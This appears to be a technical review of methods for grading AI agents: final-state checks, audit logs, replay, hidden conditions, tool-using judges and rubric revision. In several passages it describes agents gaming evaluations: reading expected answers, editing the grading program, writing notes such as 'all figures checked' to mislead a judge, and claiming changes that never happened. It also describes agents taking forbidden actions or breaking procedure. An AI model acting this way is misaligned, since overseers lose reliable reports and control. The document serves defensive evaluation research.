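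The method has four known gaps. First, the target may be wrong or too narrow, as in the flight-booking loophole described earlier. Keren and colleagues mention that other researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in *τ-bench* and corrected them in a later version. A list of conditions can be more flexible. In one of Zhu and colleagues' travel tasks, any itinerary passes if it has one valid ticket each way and a suitable hotel within the budget.

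Runs that break procedure can also pass. Cao and colleagues, whose review of passing *τ-bench* runs appears earlier, recalculated the benchmark's scores after removing runs in which the agent broke procedure or made a false statement. The share of tasks that a model completed properly in all four trials fell to between 2% and 24%, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5's share on retail tasks had been 58% before those runs were removed.

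The problem seen in *τ-bench* also appears in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent.

A third gap is that an agent can pass by doing nothing. If the shop's policy forbids a refund, R is empty and the target state matches the starting state. An agent that checks the policy and correctly refuses will pass, but so will one that crashes on its first turn, unless the grader also checks its messages. According to Keren and colleagues, the benchmark supports checks on messages and actions, but most tasks leave them out of the main score. For a task that ends in refusal, the harness should also require the eligibility lookup and a reply that explains the decision.

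Comparing final states covers only what is in the database at the end, so it misses effects that have disappeared by then.

### When a snapshot is not enough

If an agent assigns a confidential ticket to itself, reads it and assigns it back, the snapshots before and after the run will be identical. Reading another customer's address also changes no record. To catch such actions, the harness needs the trajectory or an audit log that includes reads. Zhu and colleagues check the order of events for this reason. In one of their tasks, an agent breaks a rule if it ever holds two tickets for the same journey, even if it later cancels one.

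Some changes also take time. A bank may show a refund as pending for several days, so a check that runs immediately could fail a correct run. Passing a pending refund is also risky, because the bank may later reject it. It is safer to repeat the check until the refund has a final status or a deadline passes. If the deadline passes first, the harness should mark the result as unknown.

Other people and programs may change the same records as the agent. If the agent and a shop employee both refund order 1042 during a run, the final snapshot contains two refunds, and the evaluator may attribute both to the agent. An audit log can separate them if it records which account made each request. In a test, it is simpler to keep other people and programs out of the environment. *Claw-Eval* gives every run a new sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Liang and colleagues use real calendars and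 mailboxes, so they run their tasks one at a time.

The check should use an account that can read the records but not change them, so that a bug in the check can't alter the ledger it is testing. The agent should not be able to edit the audit log.

### Replay and hidden conditions

If an environment always responds in the same way, the harness can rebuild its final state later. Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, created 4,783 simulated businesses with this property, mainly for training agents. The state after each action depends only on the state before it and the action:

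sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and T is the environment's software. Repeating the recorded actions from the same starting data s₀ always produces the same final state. A developer who finds a mistake in a state check can therefore correct it and regrade old runs without paying to run the model again.

Replay only repeats the actions the agent took, so it can't show what the agent would have done under a different policy. Replay also requires saving everything that affects the environment. Otherwise, copies can diverge, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's did.

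Jeong and Yoon also include rules that the simulated software doesn't enforce. A rule might require a matching entry in the accounting system after every refund. The software lets the agent issue the refund but doesn't create the entry. The agent can learn the rule from the company's documents, but it can't see the database query that checks for the entry after the run. If the software created the entry automatically, every agent would pass, and the test wouldn't measure whether the agent follows the rule.

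The agent must not see the query, because it could then pass the test without doing the work. An agent that can read the expected ledger can refund $85 without looking up the restocking fee. If it can edit the grading program, it doesn't even need to issue the refund. An agent may also spoil a run by accident if it lists the files in its folder and finds the answers there.

*Claw-Eval* therefore copies its grading scripts and reference answers into the sandbox only after the agent has stopped. It records the trajectory outside the sandbox, and each simulated service keeps its own log. Zhu and colleagues also had to hide from the agent whether the unclear operation had taken effect, so they assigned the two outcomes using a secret value that is not in the published code.

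This protects a single run but doesn't stop a later model from training on published tasks. *Claw-Eval* publishes its tasks and graders so that others can inspect them, and keeps additional tasks private in case models learn the public ones.

### Claw-Eval's evidence and scoring

*Claw-Eval* combines most of these methods. It has 300 tasks: 161 general office tasks, 101 that involve video, images or documents, and 38 consultations with a simulated user. Together they have 2,159 rubric items, or about seven per task. The evidence comes from three sources:

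- The trajectory, with every tool call and its result.
- Audit logs from the simulated services, with every request they received and its details.
- A snapshot taken after the run, including the files the agent produced and the output of programs that test them.

Programs check items with a definite answer, such as whether a file exists or whether the agent sent a message to the right person. A model grades items such as the quality of a text. In a sample of 300 of these items, its scores were identical to human scores 95% of the time.

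The score for a run is

score = s_safety × (0.8 × s_completion + 0.2 × s_robustness)

Completion is the weighted share of the task that the agent achieved. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors that the harness introduces on purpose. If two kinds of tool returned such errors and the agent later got one of them to work, robustness is 0.5. If the harness introduced no errors, robustness is 1.

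Safety is 1 unless the agent takes a forbidden action. It is then 0, which makes the whole score 0. A program checks the tool calls and audit logs against 125 rules about forbidden actions, spread over 86 tasks.

For example, an agent with a completion of 0.9 and a robustness of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is above the 0.75 needed to pass. If the agent also emailed someone it had no permission to contact, its score would be 0. In one task, the agent must notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people called Zhang. Nine of the 14 models tested scored 0 in all three trials because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which one was meant.

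The formula treats minor and serious violations alike because the researchers don't consider an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action even partly fit for use. They also record the type of each violation, so others can apply milder penalties to the same runs.

When the harness introduces no errors, as in the main results, the robustness term gives 0.2 points to every run without a violation. An agent can then pass with a completion score of just under 0.69. Even a run that does nothing scores at least 0.2, which is well below the pass mark.

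### Errors and consistency

To test robustness, the researchers randomly disrupted calls to the simulated services on the general tasks. At the highest setting, each call had a 60% chance of being disrupted. Of those disrupted calls, 70% returned an error and the rest got a response two to four seconds late.

Across three models, Pass@3 barely changed, but Pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with Pass^3 falling from about 71% to 56.5% and Pass@3 from about 81% to 77%. The agents could usually still finish a task in at least one of three attempts, but less often in all three, so measuring only Pass@3 would miss most of the decline.

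### What the plain model judge missed

The researchers also tested whether a single model call could replace the combination of programs and model grading. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's complete source code. They withheld only the audit logs and the snapshot. On more than 2,000 runs by five models, this judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grader found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%).

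Human reviewers who did not know which grader had flagged each disputed case agreed with the full grader on all 12 safety violations and on 13 of the 15 robustness failures. When the researchers extended the test to all 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39%.

Even with the complete audit logs added to its prompt, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and one more robustness failure, and it wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean runs. It had the rules and the evidence but didn't apply the rules reliably, and it sometimes excused the agent's actions. A program that compares each request with a list of forbidden actions avoids this problem, but it can only catch violations that someone has written a rule for.

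## Judges that inspect the environment themselves

A state check works when someone can write down in advance what the final records should contain. That is possible for an $85 refund but much harder for a spreadsheet model or a tactful message to an angry customer, because many different results would be good.

One approach is to use programs for the checks they can handle and leave the rest to a model. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated everyday tasks, uses programs to check fixed facts, such as whether the agent sent one reply in an email thread. A model then compares the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution and accepts valid alternatives. The majority vote of three model judgments matched the final assessment in 97.5% of database comparisons.

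That model still depends on a list of changes prepared for it. If the evidence is in a workbook's formulas, the judge needs to open the workbook. An agentic judge can do this if it has access to the environment as the agent left it.

### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose the shop asks an agent to forecast next quarter's refunds in a spreadsheet and message the result to the finance manager. The agent assumes 4,000 orders, a return rate of 6% and an average refund of $85, which gives 4,000 × 0.06 × $85 = $20,400. The rubric has three criteria: the return rate matches last quarter's, the forecast updates when someone changes the rate, and the finance manager has received the correct figure. A fixed program would struggle to check these criteria because every agent lays out its workbook differently.

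The judge might work as follows:

1. It opens the workbook in its native format. The forecast cell shows $20,400 but contains a typed number instead of a formula.
2. In its own copy, it changes the return rate to 8% and recalculates. The forecast should now be $27,200, but the cell still shows $20,400.
3. It queries the shop's order system and finds 228 returns on 3,800 orders last quarter, which is 6%.
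4. It queries the messaging service and finds one message to the finance manager, with the figure $20,400.
5. It marks the first and third criteria as met and the second as unmet, and cites the cell, the recalculation, the order query and the message.

A judge that received the workbook as plain text would see "$20,400" whether or not the cell held a formula, so it could easily mark the second criterion as met.

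### Keeping the judge from changing the evidence

In step 2 the judge edited a copy of a file it was grading. If it had edited the original, it would have found a return rate of 8% in its next check and wrongly attributed it to the agent. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Gandalf that guards against this in three ways.

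Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, and works on a temporary copy of the agent's folder. It runs under a separate user account with narrow permissions, because a copy offers little protection if the judge can still write to the original. Its tools can't modify the environment's data, because messages and ledgers are outside the copied folder. A judge with the agent's full messaging tool could send a message the agent had failed to send, then find that message when checking the agent's work.

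Despite these precautions, the agent can influence the judge through what it writes, such as a note in the workbook that claims "all figures checked". Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* that such text can mislead even a judge with read-only access.

### AJ-Bench: the same model with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much access to tools and the environment helps a judge. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories. Sixty-one of the tasks involve web research, 42 involve files or databases, and 52 involve slides, text documents or spreadsheets in office software.

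For the file, database and office tasks, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the end state of each run by repeating the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment. The judge could then read files, query tables or click through the document. For web research, it could open pages. In their opening example, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools can't confirm the date, but one with a browser can open the report's page and see that the latest version is dated 19 September.

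Tools raised average F1 by about 0.13 for both judges, from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 0.72 that Shi and colleagues give as their headline result is the weaker judge's score. The best of the 13 models they tested without tools was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.75, slightly above GPT-5-mini with tools but below DeepSeek with tools.

These F1 scores treat a successful run as the positive class, which makes them look better than they are. The published error rates imply that half of the office runs were successes, so a judge that passed every office run would score 0.67. The separate rates for DeepSeek are more informative:

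| Task | False acceptances: without tools | False acceptances: with tools | False rejections: without tools | False rejections: with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% | 56.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Slides | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Text documents | 38.9% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Spreadsheets | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

On file and slide tasks, nearly all the improvement came from judges accepting more of the successful runs. Even with tools, DeepSeek wrongly accepted about half of the failed runs on file tasks.

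Part of the change may come from the instructions, since looser instructions would also reduce false rejections. On office tasks, the tool-using judge's prompt included advice to focus on the main goal even if the run had some issues, while the direct judge's prompt was much shorter and had no such advice. On file and database tasks, the direct judge had to fail a run for any unmet requirement or extra content, while the tool-using judge's prompt was less strict.

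### What the ablations isolate

Shi and colleagues' clearest ablation (a test that changes one part of a system to see how much it matters) limited how many turns DeepSeek could take and kept the model and tools the same. F1 rose as the limit increased, with the largest gains at the low end, which suggests that the extra evidence itself helped. Slides and text documents benefited most.

More reasoning before each answer didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, while DeepSeek scored 0.77 with or without its reasoning mode. More kinds of evidence didn't always help either. Shi and colleagues gave judges a screenshot, a structured text description of the screen, or both. Using both worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone worked best for text documents.

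The remaining ablations tested whether the gain depends on one agent harness or one model. In a second harness, most scores stayed above those of the direct judge. The exception was GPT-5-mini on broad web research, which scored 0.51 with tools and 0.61 without them. Four other models, each tested on three kinds of task, improved in 11 of 12 comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on file tasks.

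On file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts came from misreading a tool's output and about 37% from reasoning badly about correct evidence. Few came from failing to inspect the environment. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found the seven pairs and considered the strict reading of the task, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". In another case, the judge correctly concluded that the required file didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software extracted the wrong verdict.

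### A test on investment-banking files

In AJ-Bench, judges mostly decide whether a whole run succeeded. Dücker and colleagues tested judges on individual criteria in a setting where the work is harder to check. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, has 24 tasks, such as company valuations and merger models, drawn from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. The agents had to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Each task has between 67 and 128 criteria, with 2,464 in total.

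Two investment bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. About two thirds of the criteria were met. The study calculates F1 with unmet criteria as the positive class, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores zero.

To find out what a judge needs, Dücker and colleagues had a model describe the check behind each criterion and then merged the descriptions into nine types. The largest, at 21.2% of criteria, was recomputing a figure from its inputs. Next came inspecting visual style and confirming that a number matched its source. From these types they drew three design principles:

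- The judge should choose its own steps for each criterion, since two similar criteria may require different files and tools.
- It should work in the agent's environment, with the same files, software and services, because formulas and layout can disappear when a program converts a document to text.
- It should receive written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as which sign accountants give a cost.

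Gandalf follows all three. Dücker and colleagues compared it with three existing graders, using Gemini 3 Flash as the model in each. They also tested all four on a second dataset, OpenClaw, which has 396 criteria from 24 personal tasks such as arranging schedules and contacting people. Many of those criteria depend on whether a tool changed something, such as by sending a message or creating an event.

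| Grader | Main evidence | Error on banking files | Error on personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The environment, including original files and tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read through a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

On banking files, extracted text contained most of what a judge needed, and Archipelago was only 1.1 points behind. On personal tasks, the gap grew to 16.5 points. About 80 of Archipelago's roughly 86 errors there were false rejections. It rejected half of the criteria the agent had met, probably because a sent message or a new calendar event often did not appear in the text it received.

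AutoRubric had no access to the environment, yet on the personal tasks it came within 2.3 percentage points of Gandalf, or nine errors in 396. A trajectory contains the call that sent a message and the service's reply, which is usually enough to judge by. Grading the whole set cost $1.43 with AutoRubric and $7.68 with Gandalf. Reading the trajectory was less useful for criteria about the finished document. On banking files, AutoRubric's error rate was 5.9% for matching numbers to their source but 17.0% for visual style. Gandalf did little better on style, at 16.1%.

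### A null result for extra tools and guidance

Dücker and colleagues also tested two of Gandalf's features separately on the banking tasks. They switched the environment's market-data and company-filing tools on and off, and did the same with the written guidance:

| Extra tools | Guidance | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.877 |
| Yes | No | 0.881 |
| No | Yes | 0.873 |
| No | No | 0.877 |

Neither feature produced a measurable gain. Guidance made the judge stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also rejected more met ones, and the two effects cancelled out in F1.

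Dücker and colleagues think the extra tools were redundant. When an agent looked up market data or a company filing, its tools saved the result in the folder that the judge later inspected. Many criteria also stated the expected value, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn", so the judge didn't need to look it up. They expect tools and guidance to matter more where criteria leave out such information, but they haven't shown this. The judge could open the original files in all four conditions, so the finding isn't evidence against giving judges access to the environment.

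RewardKit, a separate grader built on the same general approach, was about as accurate as Gandalf. With GPT-5.4-Mini on the banking files, RewardKit scored 0.885 with its default inputs and 0.884 with the extra evidence and guidance, while Gandalf scored 0.883. Across four models, RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less than Gandalf, and F1 differed clearly for only one model, with Gandalf 0.012 higher. The accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from letting a judge explore the files, and much less from anything specific to Gandalf.

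Gandalf's designers ran these tests themselves. They have published the banking data but not the personal tasks, so nobody else can check the results on the personal tasks, where the gap was largest. Gandalf could also use the trajectory as well as the environment, and the three older graders received no guidance. The tests compare whole products, so they can't show how much each principle contributes.

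The choice of model can also change which errors a judge makes, even when F1 barely moves. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol lowered Gandalf's F1 on banking files from 0.864 to 0.849, a difference that may be noise. But false acceptances fell from about 115 to 22 per pass through the dataset, while false rejections rose from about 111 to 266. A bank worried about undetected mistakes might prefer GPT-6.1-Sol despite its lower F1.

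### How many criteria to grade at once

AutoRubric makes a separate call for every criterion and resends the whole trajectory each time. With GPT-5.4, each call used about 357,000 input tokens, or roughly 37 million to grade one run of a task with the median 104 criteria. Grading a single task cost $189, compared with $14.36 to generate all 24 runs, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the test.

Gandalf avoids this by grading many criteria in one session, so the judge can reuse what it has already read. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria per session:

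| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost for 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Reducing the batch size helped a little, down to 16 criteria per batch. With smaller batches, the judge repeatedly reopened the same files, and the cost nearly tripled without any gain in F1.

Studies of direct judges also find that batching can reduce accuracy, though the size of the effect varies. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested direct judges on research reports and on coding trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens, and found that batching saved work but lowered accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more likely to mark criteria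 as met. By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a significant change in only 2 of 27 comparisons.

The last of these studies also found a much smaller saving from grading the whole rubric together. For two of its judges, separate calls cost only 1.56 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost came from the answers, which a judge has to write for each criterion either way, and providers charge less for repeated input. Answers wouldn't make up most of the cost for a trajectory of 357,000 tokens, where the input is far longer than any answer.

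### When the trajectory and the environment disagree

Sanayei and colleagues at Scale AI tested the same four graders against one of their own, Sauron. They used 100 runs by a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8, with 2,586 human-labelled criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge model, Gandalf and Archipelago tied at an F1 of 0.92 and Sauron scored 0.96, so each team's own grader came first in that team's test.

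The tie is hard to reconcile with the 16.5-point gap on OpenClaw. Both tests involve personal tasks, but the judge models and environments differ. Scale AI's team describes Archipelago as comparing snapshots of the environment, while Dücker and colleagues describe it as comparing files. If the snapshots included messages and calendar entries, Archipelago would have had the evidence it apparently lacked on OpenClaw. Extracted text may therefore be good enough when it covers everything the agent can change.

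Sauron searches both the trajectory and the final state. When it finds something relevant, it must record a specific claim and the location of the evidence. A separate check then opens that location and tests the claim. It compares stored values exactly and uses another model call for matters of interpretation. Sauron can mark a criterion as met only if verified claims support it. Turning off this check lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. Removing access to the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15.

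Sanayei and colleagues also planted 13 types of fault in other runs and measured paired discrimination, as Mohammadi did. Sauron scored +0.95 overall. Gandalf scored +0.09 without the trajectory and +0.67 with it, and AutoRubric scored +0.71 with it. Two of the fault types put the trajectory and the environment in conflict:

| Grader | Agent's claim contradicts the state | Write action changes nothing |
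|---|---|---|
| Sauron | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| Archipelago | +0.55 | +1.00 |
| Gandalf with trajectory | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| AutoRubric with trajectory | −0.94 | −0.20 |

A negative score means the grader flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. AutoRubric failed because it can't see the state. It does well when tool results are truthful, as they may have been on OpenClaw, but it can't detect that a reported change never happened. Gandalf could inspect the state and still missed these faults, so a judge with access to both the tool results and the state won't necessarily compare them. Each fault type had only 49 pairs, and all the runs came from one agent.

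Grouping criteria that need the same evidence also worked well for Sauron. Giving each criterion its own session raised the cost by 63% and lowered F1 by 0.01.

Sanayei and colleagues then read all 65 cases in which Sauron and the human labels disagreed. In 48 of them, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than people did, often because the result failed one clause but people considered it satisfactory overall. Only three disagreements were about the evidence, and the other 62 were about how to read the criterion.

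## Revising a rubric from human and production feedback

When a judge and a person read the same criterion differently, someone has to decide what it should mean and rewrite it, because more evidence won't settle the disagreement. A rubric also needs rewriting when the agent, its tools or the customers' requests change.

### Why criteria go stale

The refund rubric requires the agent to confirm eligibility before issuing the refund. That criterion could stop working in several ways:

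- New tools: the shop adds a refund tool that checks eligibility itself and refuses to pay if the order doesn't qualify. A judge that looks for a separate check will now fail correct runs.
- New model behaviour: a newer model hands the check to a helper agent, and the harness stores the helper's calls in another file. The judge searches the main record and finds no check.
- New requests: customers start asking for store credit. The rubric covers only refunds, so the judge passes runs that give credit on orders that don't qualify.

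Criteria can also change while the agent and the shop stay the same, because reviewers often learn what they want only by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The developers graded a model that extracted up to three well-known people or things from each tweet.

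Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Drift can make old labels unreliable. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. If the shop's reviewers decide in week three that the customer must agree to the fee first, they need to relabel the runs from weeks one and two before comparing the labels with a judge's verdicts.

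Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs of one model and prompt. Their study can't confirm this, because each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool and the outputs were short lists rather than agent runs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers), ten lay users and five models. Each wrote criteria after reading a request to a chatbot, then revised them after reading three answers. Criteria drifted in this study too. People often added criteria because an answer was wrong or incomplete, while the models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. One dietitian added a rule against potentially harmful diets after seeing an answer recommend them.

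But people also changed their criteria to match the answers they saw. After reading an answer that opened by saying a product was a poor choice for the user, one expert added a criterion that answers should give this verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting. In the refund case, a reviewer who has only seen replies that mention the fee first might start to require it, and a new agent whose replies are equally clear but mention the fee later would then fail. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether a new criterion follows from the shop's policy or a customer's need, or only from how the current agent usually replies.

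Revising criteria while grading is also tiring. A participant in *iRULER* (2026), a study of rubrics for essays, said that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

### Feedback signals and their biases

Expert labels are the usual guide for a revision, but a shop also hears from its customers and can consult its own records. Each signal misses some faults:

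| Signal | What it may reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Broken rules that customers can't see | Experts label few runs, and their standards drift |
| User corrections, such as "No, the other order" | Misunderstood requests | Customers correct only what they notice, and some have changed their minds |
| Complaints | Refunds that were too small or never arrived | Overpaid customers rarely complain, and some complaints are about the policy |
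| Reopened tickets | Problems the agent left unsolved | Some customers give up, while others reopen a ticket to ask something new |
| Reversed transactions | Payments that staff found to be wrong | Reversals come late and cover only the payments that someone checked |
| Disagreement between graders | Unclear criteria or hard cases | Graders can agree and all be wrong |

Suppose the agent refunds 20 customers too little and another 20 too much. A team that revises its rubric only from complaints will get better at catching the underpayments but may never learn about the overpayments. Experts would have to label a random sample of runs to find those.

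*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at the software company Descript that replays real users' projects and grades the results with rubrics. The system assesses a new model in less than six hours, and signs of user dissatisfaction now guide further development.

Disagreement between graders costs the least to collect of any signal because it needs no people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether it is enough by itself to guide rubric revision. Five judges applied rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chats. A model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels.

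On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. But agreement with human experts didn't improve (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the study's criteria for improvement. Disagreement can therefore show where a criterion is unclear, but a person still has to choose the right reading.

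### The revision loop

A revision usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose cases. The developer combines a random sample with runs that the feedback signals point to, and keeps some labelled runs back as a held-out set.
2. Grade. The judge applies the current rubric and cites its evidence for each criterion.
3. Compare with the labels. A separate label for each criterion is more useful than one overall grade, because it shows which criterion went wrong.
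4. Group the errors. One false acceptance may be a fluke, but ten with the same cause justify an edit.
5. Change one criterion. If the developer changes several at once, it's hard to tell which edit helped.
6. Regrade the same saved runs, including those the judge got right before.
7. Stop when further edits bring no improvement or the budget runs out, and keep the best version, which may not be the latest.

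Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give a list of possible edits for the fifth step. Applied to refunds, some of them might look like this:

- Limit when the criterion applies: "Only if the agent issued a refund."
- Replace an abstract quality with something observable: "Stated the fee before issuing the refund" instead of "handled the fee well".
- Rule out a poor substitute: "A promise to check eligibility does not count as a check."
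- Stop one strength from hiding a failure: "A polite reply does not make up for a wrong amount."

Roy and colleagues accept a rubric edit only if it makes the judge harder to fool without lowering agreement among judges by more than a set amount. They test how easily the judge is fooled by having a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The edits reduced the share of these answers that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

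*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) warns against deleting a criterion as redundant just because every run meets it, since good agents may all satisfy a necessary safety rule. The criterion will matter when a later version of the agent breaks that rule.

### When the criterion is not the problem

If an expert fails a run that the judge passes, tightening the criterion may not help, because the fault may lie in the expert's label, the evidence or the judge.

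For example, the expert may have applied last year's restocking fee. A second expert can check the label by grading the run without seeing the first verdict, and any amounts of money can be checked against the ledger. Hasanbeig and colleagues found many such errors when they revised rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. Comparing attempts by three models led them to make repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 cases. They judged 11 repairs to be improvements, four harmful and four neutral. One harmful repair accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

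Missing evidence calls for a different test, in which the developer supplies the missing record and regrades with the same rubric. In the spreadsheet study, the agents had saved their files without computed values, and the judge passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong outputs. After Hasanbeig and colleagues recalculated the spreadsheets, the judge passed 30% to 35% with the same rubric.

A weak judge may ignore the criterion altogether. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing criteria for 1,000 medical conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama models. A judge that follows the rubric should then reverse its verdict, but this happened in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the Llama cases. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been imperfect opposites. Even so, rewording a criterion will do little for a judge that so often keeps its verdict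 when the criterion is reversed.

If the label proves correct, the judge has the evidence and a stronger judge makes the same mistake, the criterion is probably at fault. It may leave unclear how to grade a run that meets only part of it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that model judges were stricter than human experts and suggests that the two groups treated partly met criteria differently. Most of Sauron's disagreements with people, described in the previous section, were similar. A criterion such as "explained the fee and the payment date" should therefore state whether explaining only the fee is enough.

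### A stricter criterion for refunds

The example grader from the first section correctly failed 16 of 20 faulty refund runs and wrongly failed 8 of 80 correct ones. Suppose that in three of the four faulty runs it passed, the agent checked eligibility for one of the customer's orders and then refunded a different one. The judge accepted any earlier eligibility check as meeting the criterion "The agent confirmed eligibility before issuing the refund".

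The labels are right and the record contains both order numbers, so the developer rewrites the criterion: "Before each refund, an eligibility check on the same order number passed. Cite both steps." The judge then regrades all 100 runs:

| | Before: fails the run | Before: passes the run | After: fails the run | After: passes the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty runs | 16 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 80 correct runs | 8 | 72 | 14 | 66 |

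The judge now catches the three faulty runs, but it also rejects six more correct runs. In those six, the agent checked eligibility using a return number, and the judge didn't connect that number to the order.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |

F1 falls slightly while balanced accuracy rises, so the choice of measure could decide whether the developer keeps the edit. Calculating what the edit costs is more useful. In 1,000 runs with a 5% fault rate, the stricter criterion would catch about 7.5 more faulty runs and wrongly flag about 71 more correct ones. If reviewing each flagged run takes $2 worth of a person's time, the extra reviews cost about $158, or $21 for each additional fault caught. The edit is worth keeping if an undetected fault costs the shop more than $21.

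A second edit might avoid the trade-off. The developer adds a rule that a check on a return number counts if the shop's records link that number to the refunded order. If this fixes all six new false rejections and the judge still catches the same 19 faulty runs, precision rises to 0.70 and F1 to 0.81. These figures are probably too high, because the developer wrote both edits after reading the same runs that the judge regraded.

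### Judgment Labs' test

Judgment Labs' product automates rubric revision. After each round of grading, a model compares the verdicts with human labels and other feedback, looks for patterns in the errors and proposes a focused change to the rubric. This repeats until the model finds no further improvements.

Gujjar and Li ran their test on the company's traffic. Human experts had labelled each run for hallucinations, defined as claims or actions that the trajectory, tool results or system state didn't support.

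| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a direct judge | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Agentic judge, first rubric | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Agentic judge, after five revisions | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Before the revisions, the agentic judge scored only 0.02 higher than the direct judge. The revisions then added 0.12, so most of the reported gain came with the revised rubric rather than the ability to search. Recall and precision both improved, which means the revisions did more than make the judge stricter.

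Gujjar and Li don't report how many runs they used, how many experts labelled them or how often those experts agreed, and they give no error bars. The number of runs matters because, with only 100, the rise in recall from 0.80 to 0.88 could easily be chance. The published figures imply that about 30% of the runs were faulty, so the rise would mean two or three more faults caught in 100 runs, or about 24 in 1,000.

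They also don't say whether the final test used held-out runs. If they used the same labels to guide the five revisions and to measure the result, part of the gain may come from fitting the rubric to those runs. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on model judges, covers how developers created their test set, whether they changed the criteria after tuning and when they stopped.

Gujjar and Li also report no result for the direct judge with the revised rubric. If GPT-5.4 had scored close to 0.79 with it, a team could get most of the benefit without paying for an agentic judge. Alternatively, the revisions may have helped only because the agentic judge could search for the evidence they required.

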